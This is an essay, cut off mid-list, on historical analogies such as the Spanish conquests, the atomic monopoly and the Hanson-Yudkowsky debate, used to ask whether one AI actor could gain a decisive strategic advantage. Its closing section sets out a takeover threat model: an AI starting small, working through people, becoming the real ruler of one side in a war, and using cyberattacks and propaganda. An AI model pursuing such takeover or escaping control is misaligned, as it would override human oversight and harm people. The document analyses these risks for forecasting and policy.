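# Historical analogies for one technology actor gaining a decisive advantage, and what the spread of infrastructure software suggests about AI

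## What a decisive advantage is, and why forecasters look to history for one

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that it gives one faction or entity the capability to "take over the world", as the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo puts it in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), defining it as a degree of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forecasters of advanced AI disagree about whether any company, government or AI system could reach such a position. Because nobody has built such AI yet, they base much of their argument on history: the Spanish conquests in the Americas, the Industrial Revolution, the American monopoly on the atomic bomb and, in recent arguments, the spread of electricity and the internet.

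Bostrom defines a decisive advantage by what an actor could do, so a government that could take over the world but chose not to would still have one. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a Substack essay, adds "plausible political will" to the definition, on the grounds that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly count as decisive. Bostrom's version is more useful for reading history because it separates what an actor could have done from what it did.

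Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the era. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since a ruler may also need to be safe from attack, now and later.

Nearly a decade before the book, Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, named the condition that such an advantage could produce. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. A singleton could also form by agreement, so a decisive advantage is only one way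 to create one. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, partly because he extrapolated from the historical move from bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI that is far more capable. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by speed. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book, sets out his model in *Superintelligence 6* (2014):

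rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Past what Bostrom called the crossover, most of the effort comes from the AI itself, so each gain helps produce the next. Grace did not find the argument for a quick takeoff convincing, and she used Google to show how far an ordinary organisation is from crossover. If Google made web search 10 per cent faster and its staff spent half a per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05 per cent of its working time, and its next improvement would come 1.0005 times as fast.

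Writers in this field call a takeoff local if it happens inside one project, and soft if it spreads over years and many actors. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that a soft takeoff would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. A project that went through a fast, local takeoff could be decades of ordinary progress ahead before anyone reacted. In a soft takeoff, several projects advance at once, and the leader has much more trouble getting far ahead.

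### Four kinds of advantage

Comparisons in this debate often start with one kind of advantage and end with another. Four need separating:

- Being ahead: rivals have not yet reached the place where the leader stands. The Soviet Union was ahead in space after Sputnik.
- Dominating a market: most customers use one supplier, as most people who search the web use Google.
- Being able to coerce rivals: the holder can threaten harm that the others cannot return, as the United States could while it alone had the atomic bomb.
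- Being able to rule everyone: nobody anywhere can refuse the holder or later overthrow it. History has no complete example. Spanish rule over the former Aztec and Inca empires is the familiar partial one, and it stopped at the edge of the conquered lands.

Only the ability to rule everyone is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

Dominating the world would take far more than dominating a market, and readers of Grace's next instalment, *Superintelligence 7* (2014), tried to quantify the difference. They started from an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. One reader thought this too strict, since a project that could beat the main armies would not need half the world's economy. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would give the team only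 a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets taken by force than to seize the world's resources. He allowed that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if the value of AI research rose sharply and without warning, but he thought this unlikely.

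An actor may also be able to coerce others without being able to rule them. In the same discussion, Joshua Fox suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few atomic bombs and kept building more. Another reader replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. In that reader's view, losing a few more cities might only have prompted it to overrun the rest of Europe. Grace found Fox's scenario plausible for the United States, which was already a large part of the world, but she thought any small group inside the country would have struggled to take that power for itself.

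### Who would hold the power

Grace's remark is relevant to why people care about decisive advantages. If one AI project pulled far ahead of the rest, the result would depend on whether a state, a firm or the AI itself ended up in charge.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by whether AI would give one actor a decisive advantage. In what the paper calls the dominance doctrine, the winner is usually a state or an alliance. AI systems take over AI research, so a small lead grows. The leader uses that lead to develop new weapons and defences, perhaps including cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, and then stops every other AI programme by threat or by force. Throughout, the people in charge must keep control of their own system. Holders of the extinction doctrine expect much the same pace of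 progress but think the AI would escape control, leaving no human winner. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over a great deal of human work without giving anyone the military means to prevail over everyone else. Amadori and colleagues add that, even under the dominance doctrine, a state that won the race might not stay stable at home.

A firm is in a weaker position than a state because it operates on a state's territory and under its laws. To use a technical lead to take power, it would have to overpower its own government, win it over or hide its actions from it. Bostrom also thought a small elite or a single individual could hold a decisive advantage. They would need the other members of their organisation to cooperate or remain unaware of what they were doing.

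Past human restraint may be weak evidence of how an AI would use a decisive advantage. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) restates Bostrom's argument that the things which dissuade a human organisation from using such an advantage would restrain a machine less. One example is aversion to risk, which a participant in Grace's reading group applied to 1945, when the United States would probably have declined even odds of world hegemony or destruction. An AI with no such aversion might accept them. American conduct after 1945 is therefore better evidence of what governments do with an advantage than of what an AI system would do.

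### How historical comparison entered the debate

The idea of a runaway lead is older than the term. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than people would also be better at designing machines, so each machine could design a better one until machines far surpassed people. Historical comparison became a method of argument in late 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on their blogs how quickly an AI could improve itself. The posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

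Hanson's founding example was an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help its staff build better tools. UberTool keeps its main improvements to itself until it can burst out and "take over the world". By this Hanson meant that it would gain a very large market position, with costs low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

He then offered the real case of Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and led a team that did so for years. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By Hanson's account, few plans ever fitted the UberTool story better, yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed without coming close to displacing anybody. Hanson asked why a small team of AI minds should fare differently,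 and listed factors that make the gap between competitors wide or narrow. Yudkowsky accepted every factor and added several of his own, but he thought the case was too small. He wanted to compare AI with the appearance of animal and human brains, and thought even farming was too small a comparison. He argued that human brains took over and Engelbart did not mainly because of how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of improvement, and how much earlier wins help to secure later ones.

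Carl Shulman (2011), then at the Singularity Institute, imagined a state whose "AI Manhattan Project" makes it the only country with advanced AI for months or even years. Rivals only months behind might then be many generations behind in technology. He thought a gap that large would be much more likely than any single new weapon to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed opponents.

Bostrom's 2014 book brought these strands together by claiming that a single AI project might get far enough ahead to achieve whatever goals it had on a global scale. In *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, Miles Brundage (2015) found its analogies provocative but considered the question still open. He cited Hanson's reply to Bostrom, which argued that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it and no plausible way for one project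 to outrun the rest of the world. Grace's readers were already discussing historical cases of small groups with superior technology. Some pointed to Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires with a few hundred Spaniards each, but others objected that disease and local allies explained much of their success.

Between 2018 and 2020 the debate shifted to slower takeoffs. Many people had come to expect AI to arrive like the Industrial Revolution, with growth spread over many projects, and they often cited Christiano. Kokotajlo (2019) responded in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* with what he called an argument by analogy to historical cases. He later wrote that one of its key arguments had an important flaw, and fixed what he could.

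By then the comparisons had also entered policy. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center described a DeepMind program's 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol as China's "Sputnik moment". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how the belief that the first country to reach human-level AI would hold lasting dominance spread among Biden administration officials after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The article comes from a critic of the race story, but the language it documents appears in the American AI Action Plan of 2025, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his widely read *Situational Awareness* (2024), had compared the arrival of superintelligence to the start of the atomic era, predicting that those who have it would completely dominate those who do not.

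The atomic bomb can also be used to argue against a lasting advantage. In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes the writer Dan Wang, who doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence when it could not keep one on the bomb. Roggeveen observes that the lesson depends on the period. The Second World War would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the bomb first, but it is less clear that coming second or third mattered so much in the Cold War.

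The comparison of AI to infrastructure has gained ground in 2025 and 2026. China's top economic planning body likened AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and standards. In this view, there is no finish line. Success depends on how widely others adopt a technology, so a country can succeed without being the first to build any particular machine.

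### Three positions

Some forecasters hold that a modest lead can become domination. They point to small forces that overthrew empires and argue that AI could turn a lead of months into a technological gap that once took decades to open. Kokotajlo added the claim that this could happen even in a soft takeoff, which makes the position harder to dismiss for readers who find an overnight leap implausible.

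Their opponents hold that advantages spread because rivals buy, copy and steal what the leader has found, and that weaker powers form coalitions against a frontrunner. They regard Engelbart's laboratory and the short-lived atomic monopoly as typical, and the conquests as exceptions that depended heavily on circumstances an AI project would not share.

The infrastructure comparison leads to a third position, which is primarily about money and secondarily about power. Its supporters expect AI to behave like operating systems, web servers and cloud platforms, which other software runs on. They expect it to spread almost everywhere, with most of the gains going to the people who build on it. They argue that owners of infrastructure rarely capture much of its value unless they can lock customers in by making it so expensive or inconvenient to leave that users stay even when a better product exists.

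## How historical comparisons are judged

The three positions rest on different pieces of history, so judging between them depends largely on what makes one comparison better than another. Forecasters disagree about that too. In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at below 1 per cent, and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent. Hanson attributed the gap to a deeper disagreement about which generalisations to rely on.

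### Outside and inside views

In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguished between two ways of forecasting. A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the plan, the obstacles and the likely course of events in the case at hand. A forecaster who takes the outside view ignores most of these details, picks a class of similar past cases and looks at how they turned out. This is also called reference class forecasting, which Kokotajlo defines in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"* as working out an event's probability from how often similar events happened in similar situations.

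Experiments on planning favour the outside view, and Yudkowsky describes two of them in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. In the first, people asked for detailed plans of their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In the second, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days early but finished one day early, as they said they usually had in the past.

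In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson tried to apply the method to AI. He put the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry in one class because each time growth switched to a much faster rate with little warning. He explained his estimates of the early rates in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. The population rose from some 10,000 to about 4 million over about 2 million years of hunting and gathering, so it doubled roughly every 250,000 years. Farming populations doubled about every 860 years, and the industrial economy doubled every 58 years at first and later every 15. Hanson extended the series to a new economy that doubles every week to month. He expected only moderate inequality between first movers and everyone else, since first movers seemed to have gained less with each transition.

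Yudkowsky objected that this was reasoning by surface analogy. Hanson replied in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* that all reasoning ignores some details in favour of others, and that the right details depend on the question. For example, one needs a hammer's length and the mass of its head to work out how hard it hits, but its texture and colour to decide whether it would look good on a wall. A mask with the same texture and colour is therefore a useful comparison when decorating but not when choosing tools. For AI, Hanson preferred the concepts that economists use to study growth and innovation, because thousands of researchers had spent decades trying them out on different events. Yudkowsky preferred the concept of optimisation. Few other analysts had adopted it, and Hanson thought it was up to Yudkowsky to show that it worked.

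Yudkowsky answered that different problems call for different methods. If every part of a system behaves predictably, an engineer can take a strong inside view and calculate something nobody has ever seen, such as the path of the first Moon rocket. If the new case closely resembles many old ones, as a student's next essay does, the outside view does better. When the underlying causes have changed, he thought a forecaster could manage only a weak inside view, which means tracing the causes as far as possible and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions where the support strongly favors one side. Yudkowsky put self-improving AI in this category, and he was prepared to say that progress should speed up but not that its doubling time would halve.

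His main example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In 2008 he had no objection to others extending the trend to 2015. He would not extend it past the arrival of machines much smarter than people, because human engineers thinking at human speed had produced it. He saw no reason to expect the old rate to continue if minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering. A forecaster who extends a trend past a change in its causes needs a separate argument that it will continue.

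Hanson conceded part of this, giving a probability of between a quarter and a half that his series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. But the objection weakens Hanson's forecast more than it supports Yudkowsky's. Even if the old trend breaks, that doesn't determine who gains, because faster progress could take place inside one project or across a whole economy.

Yudkowsky also complained about what he called reference class tennis, in which each side picks the class of cases that suits it. Hanson grouped AI with farming and industry. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to choose, he would group it with the origin of life and the shift from evolutionary to human design. Another writer, known as taw, grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which he said had a success rate of zero. Whatever happens, someone will be able to claim afterward that it fit their class.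 In the comments under the same post, Hanson denied that he was trying to close the discussion. He proposed that each side say which details its concepts leave out and how well those concepts have worked for others. Yudkowsky wanted to list the underlying events without labels such as "singularity" and see how much they still implied about AI. He thought the inference from agriculture to self-improving AI looked weak without those labels.

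Neither method has much of a record on questions this large. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which trend-fitting and causal reasoning had clashed in the way he described. Hanson, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), put human-level AI at least a century away, partly because the AI boom of the time looked to him like earlier ones. It has since outgrown them, which counts against his choice of reference class, though his forecast cannot yet be settled. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested making both methods easier to check by having each side write down curves for the return on investment in intelligence, then state which historical observations would prove its assumptions wrong.

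### What lets one competitor outrun the rest

In *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson imagined several firms competing to make the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower, and proposed fifteen factors that determine how far the best version exceeds the second best, the average or the worst. The larger the gap, the more the other firms should worry that this round of competition will be their last.

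| Factor | How it works | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Resource variance | Competitors have unequal resources | Widens it |
| Cumulative advantage | Earlier wins make later ones easier | Widens it |
| Grab it first | Something valuable costs little to seize and defend | Widens it |
| Competitor count | More firms take part | Shrinks the lead over second place, increases the lead over the average |
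| Competitor effort | Firms work longer or spend more before the market compares them | Widens it |
| Lumpy design | Quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones | Widens it |
| Interdependence | Firms supply each other, so suppliers share in the winner's gains | Narrows it |
| Information leaks | Rivals find out what the leader is doing and copy it | Narrows it |
| Shared standards | Common designs make leaked information easier to use | Narrows it |
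| Legal barriers | The law keeps firms from sharing standards, information or inputs | Widens it |
| Antitrust | Society prevents a few firms from winning too much | Narrows it |
| Sharing deals | Firms own stakes in each other or share values | Mixed: they share more information but also tolerate larger gaps |
| Niche density | Each firm can adapt to a different niche | Lets several survive |
| Quality sensitivity | Buyers may react strongly or weakly to differences in quality | Widens it if they react strongly |
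| Network effects | Users prefer to be on the same product, whatever its quality | Can give one product most of the users |

The list covers gaps in quality and gaps in success. A firm whose product is only slightly better, or no better, can still take most of a market if users want the product that other users have. A large market share is therefore poor evidence of a large technical lead.

Hanson's expectations about AI depend heavily on how lumpy innovation is, meaning how much of the progress comes from a few big insights. If most of it does, one team could find those insights and get far ahead of everyone else. He told AI Impacts that innovation consists mostly of many small things, with a few bigger ones now and then, and that academic progress is not lumpy in any field when measured by citations. He had explained Engelbart's failure to displace anyone in the same way, saying that useful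 tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community.

A leader's head start may also affect how fast the whole field moves. In *Competition, Shifting Leadership, and Industry Progress*, Denrell and Fang (2021) built a simple formal model of firms that learn and imitate, in which an industry makes more progress when its firms begin at similar levels than when one superior firm begins ahead. The conditions under which firms copy each other therefore affect how far the industry gets, in addition to helping followers catch up.

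One factor Yudkowsky added was structure variance. Competitors with very different designs will differ more in performance and may find each other's standards less useful. Another was rivalness, or whether one actor's use of a resource prevents others from using it. Many actors can use the same good design, but an AI that took over the internet's poorly defended computing power could keep other AIs out of it. He also listed influences on whether competitors hold back or share, such as their ambition, whether they have similar values and whether they can make binding agreements to divide the proceeds.

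He focused mostly on structure variance, the self-improvement implied in cumulative advantage, and recursivity, his name for how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its next round of work. Recursivity is easy to confuse with cumulative advantage. Winning a contract gives a builder a cumulative advantage, because there is more money to bid for the next one, but the finished house does not help design another house. Better design software is recursive because the team that builds it can use it at once to design the next version.

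The shorter each round of improvement is, the further a leading project can pull ahead. Suppose each round makes a project 10 per cent more capable, and one project is a year ahead of another. If a round takes a year, the leader is 10 per cent more capable. If a round takes a month, the leader is about 3.1 times as capable (1.1 to the power of 12). This assumes that each round keeps yielding 10 per cent, although the easiest improvements may run out, and that the follower does not obtain the leader's discoveries before making them itself. Hanson was not sure he understood the idea of recursivity, and saw no reason why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams that build tools. The disagreement is therefore partly about how long each round takes and how much of each gain stays inside the project.

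### Life, farming and industry

Hanson used his list to explain a contrast in the distant past. The form of life that all known organisms belong to seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, whereas farming and industry enriched the people who started them but also spread to many others. In the discussion thread *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, Hanson describes a live debate about AI, on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than first movers did in the farming and industrial revolutions. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards, when 20 fewer people took a side.

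Almost everything favoured a runaway lead for the first self-copying molecule. A few copying errors produced molecules that copied themselves better, and these became the starting point for the next round. In Hanson's terms, this is an extreme cumulative advantage, and in Yudkowsky's it is recursivity. Nothing leaked, because neighbouring molecules could not adopt the method. Improvements passed only from parent to copy, so they spread by displacing whatever lacked them. As Yudkowsky points out, there was nobody outside to trade improvements with.

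The case has a weakness as evidence about competition. Yudkowsky thought it unlikely that other replicators had arisen and failed to catch on. If he was right, early life had no rivals to defeat. That fits his prediction of an unprecedented kind of process, but the case offers little help in predicting how the first AI project would do against another one three months behind.

The first farmers had rivals who could learn to farm by watching them, asking questions and obtaining seed. Hanson attributes the smaller gap mainly to such leaks of information, which people could use partly because they shared more standards. In *Outside View of Singularity* he gives three reasons why the advantage of going first has shrunk.

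One reason is that later economies doubled in fewer human generations. Assuming 25 years per generation, a doubling took about 9,000 generations among hunter-gatherers, 34 among farmers and just over two in early industrial times. If a first mover's advantage lasts for a fixed share of a doubling time, later leaders had fewer generations to outbreed everyone else before others found similar innovations. Hanson warns that this reason is sensitive to the length of a generation. It may not carry over to AI, since software can be copied far faster than people can raise children.

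He considered his other two reasons more robust. As people get better at sharing information, a new idea can spread without its inventors displacing anyone. And groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain began the Industrial Revolution, but industry spread quickly among connected countries, so Britain did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. Western Europe as a whole gained substantially relative to the rest of the world. The lesson therefore depends on whether the comparison is between countries or between regions.

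One of Hanson's readers raised a similar problem with units in a comment on the 2011 debate. The first creatures with human-level intelligence came to dominate all other creatures, the reader observed, but the first farmers did not come to dominate all other humans. Farming is the closer comparison if AI is a technique that people adopt, but the rise of humans over other animals becomes more relevant if AI systems are competitors in their own right, with their own ways of passing on what they learn.

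Another reader doubted that AI techniques would leak to rivals as farming and industrial techniques did. Rivals could easily work out how a plough or an engine was made, but a company can keep its code on its own server. A reply in the debate thread was that software is easier to steal than physical technology. Distant history cannot settle this, because whether secrets leak from AI projects depends on staff, security and published research, which people can observe now.

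### Choosing the cases

The planning experiments worked because the researchers had many cases of the same kind. A student's next essay resembles the last ten about as closely as those ten resemble one another, and nobody chose the ten to support a conclusion. Yudkowsky treats both conditions as necessary before anyone relies on the outside view alone. Comparisons between AI and the Industrial Revolution meet neither condition. They can still suggest a mechanism to look for, but counting past transitions does not give a reliable probability for the next one.

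A forecaster who already knows how each case ended can easily choose the ones that support a favoured answer. Yudkowsky accused Hanson of this in an argument about contact with aliens. Hanson took past contacts between peoples as the obvious comparison, and Yudkowsky asked why he did not instead plot how contacts had become more peaceful as technology improved and extend that trend to predict very peaceful aliens. Yudkowsky suspected that people often reach a conclusion from the details of a case and then look for a reference class that agrees with it. One safeguard is to fix the rule for including cases before looking at their outcomes, for example by taking every firm that led a given industry at a given date.

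Historical comparisons should count failures as well as successes. Five examples of small groups seizing enormous power would be much more impressive if six groups had tried than if five thousand had. An investor considering UberTool, Hanson's imaginary company, faces the same problem. Hanson noted that sets of tools sometimes go through periods of rapid mutual improvement, but these usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three such periods in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. An investor who studied only those three would badly overrate the company's chances.

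The actors being compared also need to be of the same kind. Hanson drew up his factors for firms, which courts and competition authorities can break up. One commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out that no antitrust law applies between governments, though other countries disapprove of states that try to expand. An industrial case may therefore understate how far a state could go. It may also overstate what a firm could do if a reader mistakes control of a market for control of a country.

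### How a comparison brings a policy with it

The comparison people choose for AI often influences which policy they choose. *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 comparisons that experts, politicians and the public have used, including a brain, an alien, a weapon and the new electricity. Maas finds that such comparisons can influence what engineers build, what scholars study, which problems politicians take up, which remedies they consider and how judges apply the law.

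Maas's list includes AI as a "critical strategic asset", like nuclear weapons, and as a "generally enabling technology", like electricity. Officials thinking of nuclear weapons will tend to ask who gets there first and how to keep the technology from rivals, while those thinking of electricity are more likely to ask how quickly firms and households can use it. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* reports Maas's view that neither description is strictly right or wrong, since each suits some purposes. That is reasonable advice for someone drafting a law, but a forecaster has less freedom to choose, because one comparison will better predict whether rivals can copy the leader in time.

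Maas gives several examples of word choices that imply a conclusion. The definition of AI affects which measures people use to compare countries, and so which country they believe is ahead. Proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes, treat AI as a dangerous material that inspectors can track, while proposals for an AI version of CERN, the European physics laboratory, treat it as research that countries would rather pay for together. In copyright cases, people suing the makers of image generators have called the generators collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work. Some defenders instead compare them to an inspector who measures every picture, which suggests that training a model doesn't break the law.

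The effect has limits. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher policing, while those who read about it as a "virus" put more emphasis on measures resembling public health. A majority of the "virus" group still preferred law and order, though a smaller one than in the "beast" group. Historical comparisons may have more influence when officials must decide quickly and have little else to go on. Under the heading "More like Munich or more like Korea?", an essay from the Rockefeller Foundation describes the Johnson administration's 1965 debate over Vietnam as ultimately a dispute between analogies.

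### Six questions to ask of a comparison

1. What caused the lead in the historical case, and would the same cause operate in the new one? If something different would drive the outcome, the old trend is weak evidence.
2. Was the leader a firm, a state, a whole region or a species, and does the forecast concern the same kind of actor?
3. Would someone who did not know the outcome have chosen this case, and how many similar attempts failed?
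4. How quickly could others copy, buy or steal what the leader had, compared with how quickly the leader was moving?
5. Did the leader's own output help it make the next improvement, how long did each round take, and who else received the benefit?
6. What did the leader actually gain: a place ahead of its rivals, most of a market, the ability to coerce others, or the ability to rule them?

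## The view that a modest lead can become domination

Forecasters who hold this view argue that a few leads, some of them very small at first, have ended in domination, even if most have not, and that advanced AI could bring back the conditions that made this possible. Yudkowsky cites evolution, in which one species came to control the fate of the others. Kokotajlo cites the early sixteenth century, when small bands of Europeans overthrew two empires and seized ports around the Indian Ocean.

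### Human brains as a precedent

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky responded to the Engelbart example by asking how Engelbart's case differed from the "two previous occasions in history where a world takeover successfully occurred". He meant the first self-copying molecule and the human brain.

Yudkowsky's account of the human case distinguishes the thing that improves from the process that improves it. Before humans, natural selection was the process, and it improved plants and animals. A beaver can build a dam but cannot work out how to build a beehive, and whatever a cat learns is lost when it dies. Lasting improvements had to come through the genes, and natural selection takes hundreds of generations to change anything and millions of years to produce a complex new design. Humans had a second process, because they could invent almost any kind of thing and, through language and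 later writing, pass their inventions on to people who improved them further. Yudkowsky pointed out that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon. Species that still relied on natural selection could not keep up.

The biological difference behind human dominance was fairly small. Yudkowsky noted that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 per cent of their DNA and diverged only a few million years ago. A human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, yet three or four chimpanzees working together cannot match one person. He guessed that one improvement led to another. Modelling other individuals may have helped our ancestors model themselves, which made language possible and led to politics and competition to outwit each other. He admitted that the fossils do not show what happened in what order, and he thought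 they only "lightly" suggest a threshold past which a mind suddenly becomes far more powerful.

Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to be a bigger break than the human brain. Humans have transformed their tools and knowledge, but they have done it with much the same brain that the first farmers had. An AI able to rewrite its own code would also be improving the thing that does the improving. He compared this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it:

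spending the interest: y = m × t

reinvesting it: dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(m × t)

Here y is the total return, t is time and m is the rate of return. If m is 1 per year, the first investor has 5 units after five years and the second has about 148. Yudkowsky thought AI research would either fizzle out, because each improvement helped too little with the next, or run away. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He offered no measurements to support this.

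Hanson thought the theory explained history poorly. If changes to the process that produces improvements matter most, the arrival of humans should have raised growth far more than farming or industry did, but he found the three jumps similar in size. He also doubted that being able to rewrite itself would be enough for an AI to do it well. Yudkowsky replied that he had never claimed that only changes to the improving process matter. Farming, for example, did not change human brains, but it produced surpluses that supported cities, specialists and eventually writing.

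In his other objection, which applies more directly to competition between AI projects, Hanson asked what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to others. Chimpanzees could not copy the innovations in human brains because useful genes rarely cross between species, so those innovations spread only as humans themselves did. Farming and industry, by contrast, spread to people who had not developed them.

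Yudkowsky answered that an improvement to one AI program would be hard to use in another with a different design. Someone writing a new program in 2008 could obtain data to train it on, but the program had to learn nearly everything from scratch. Even if AIs began to trade improvements, he added, humans would be left out, because nobody could install a better algorithm in a human brain.

His description of the field is out of date. Developers now routinely download trained models and build on them, and most leading language models are variants of the same basic design. His point about humans still holds, but two AI companies' products have far more in common than human and chimpanzee brains do, so the precedent is a poor guide to a contest between the companies.

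In *Surprised by Brains*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote during the debate, two observers who have never seen intelligence argue about whether humans will achieve anything important. The sceptic points out that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without producing any complex machinery, and that chimpanzees, which share 95 per cent of their genes with humans, ought to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. Both objections sound sensible but lead to the wrong forecast. Yudkowsky said in the comments that he mainly meant the dialogue to stop readers from dismissing a possibility because it seemed absurd. He did not offer the precedent as proof, and wrote that if the dialogue proved anything, "the debate would have just ended".

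The precedent can also be used to test arguments against a fast takeoff. *contra yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* argued that brains are already reasonably efficient and that progress is largely smooth. A commenter objected that this case proved too much, because it failed to explain why humans could pull away from other animals but AI could not pull away from humans.

### Three conquests

According to *Foom & Doom 1*, advocates of a fast, local takeoff typically pictured a small team's system becoming superintelligent using very little computing power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that an AI might be able to take over without first becoming more powerful than the rest of the world combined, which others had thought necessary.

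Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. The capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000. On the way, he fought some of the local peoples and recruited others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor let him into the city, and Cortés took him hostage and governed through him. The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice as large to arrest Cortés. He marched back to the coast, defeated it and added the survivors to his army. By July 1520 the capital had risen against the Spaniards, and they fought their way out with heavy losses. They took refuge in Tlaxcala, where people were already thinking of revolt, and raised a wider rebellion while smallpox spread through the region. For the final assault in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards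 and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca empire was much larger than the Aztec one, but it was suffering from an epidemic and a civil war. The emperor had just defeated his brother when he agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed him, held him captive for months and then killed him. Pizarro took the capital, Cuzco, with help from some of the Inca generals, and the Spaniards then ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards also fought each other, and their control was not complete until 1572.

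In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize strategic harbours around the Indian Ocean, which carried most of the world's trade, and to keep everyone else from trading there. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro had. Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat better than those of his enemies, though some enemies had more cannons and gunpowder. He often faced much larger forces and depended on local allies. According to Kokotajlo, he had carried out the plan by 1513, without help from plague or civil war.

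Kokotajlo thought that the Europeans owed their success to skill in strategy and diplomacy as well as better weapons. He doubted that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them to use it expertly and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than the Spanish did. He thought the Europeans had gained their strategic and diplomatic skill through practice. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro's plan resembled what Cortés had done, and the Portuguese had spent more than a century taking ports and building forts around Africa.

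He concluded that a small force can occasionally conquer large parts of the world despite four handicaps:

- **Few resources.** Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. An AI could likewise begin with very little and work through people, perhaps by advising one side in a human war and ending up as its real ruler.
- **Only slightly better technology and cunning.** An AI might not need any new physical technology. Better software for drones, missile defence, cyberattacks and propaganda could be enough.
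- **Poor information.** Cortés knew of the Aztecs only through rumours of a wealthy empire. An AI that knew little about the world at first could learn as it went.
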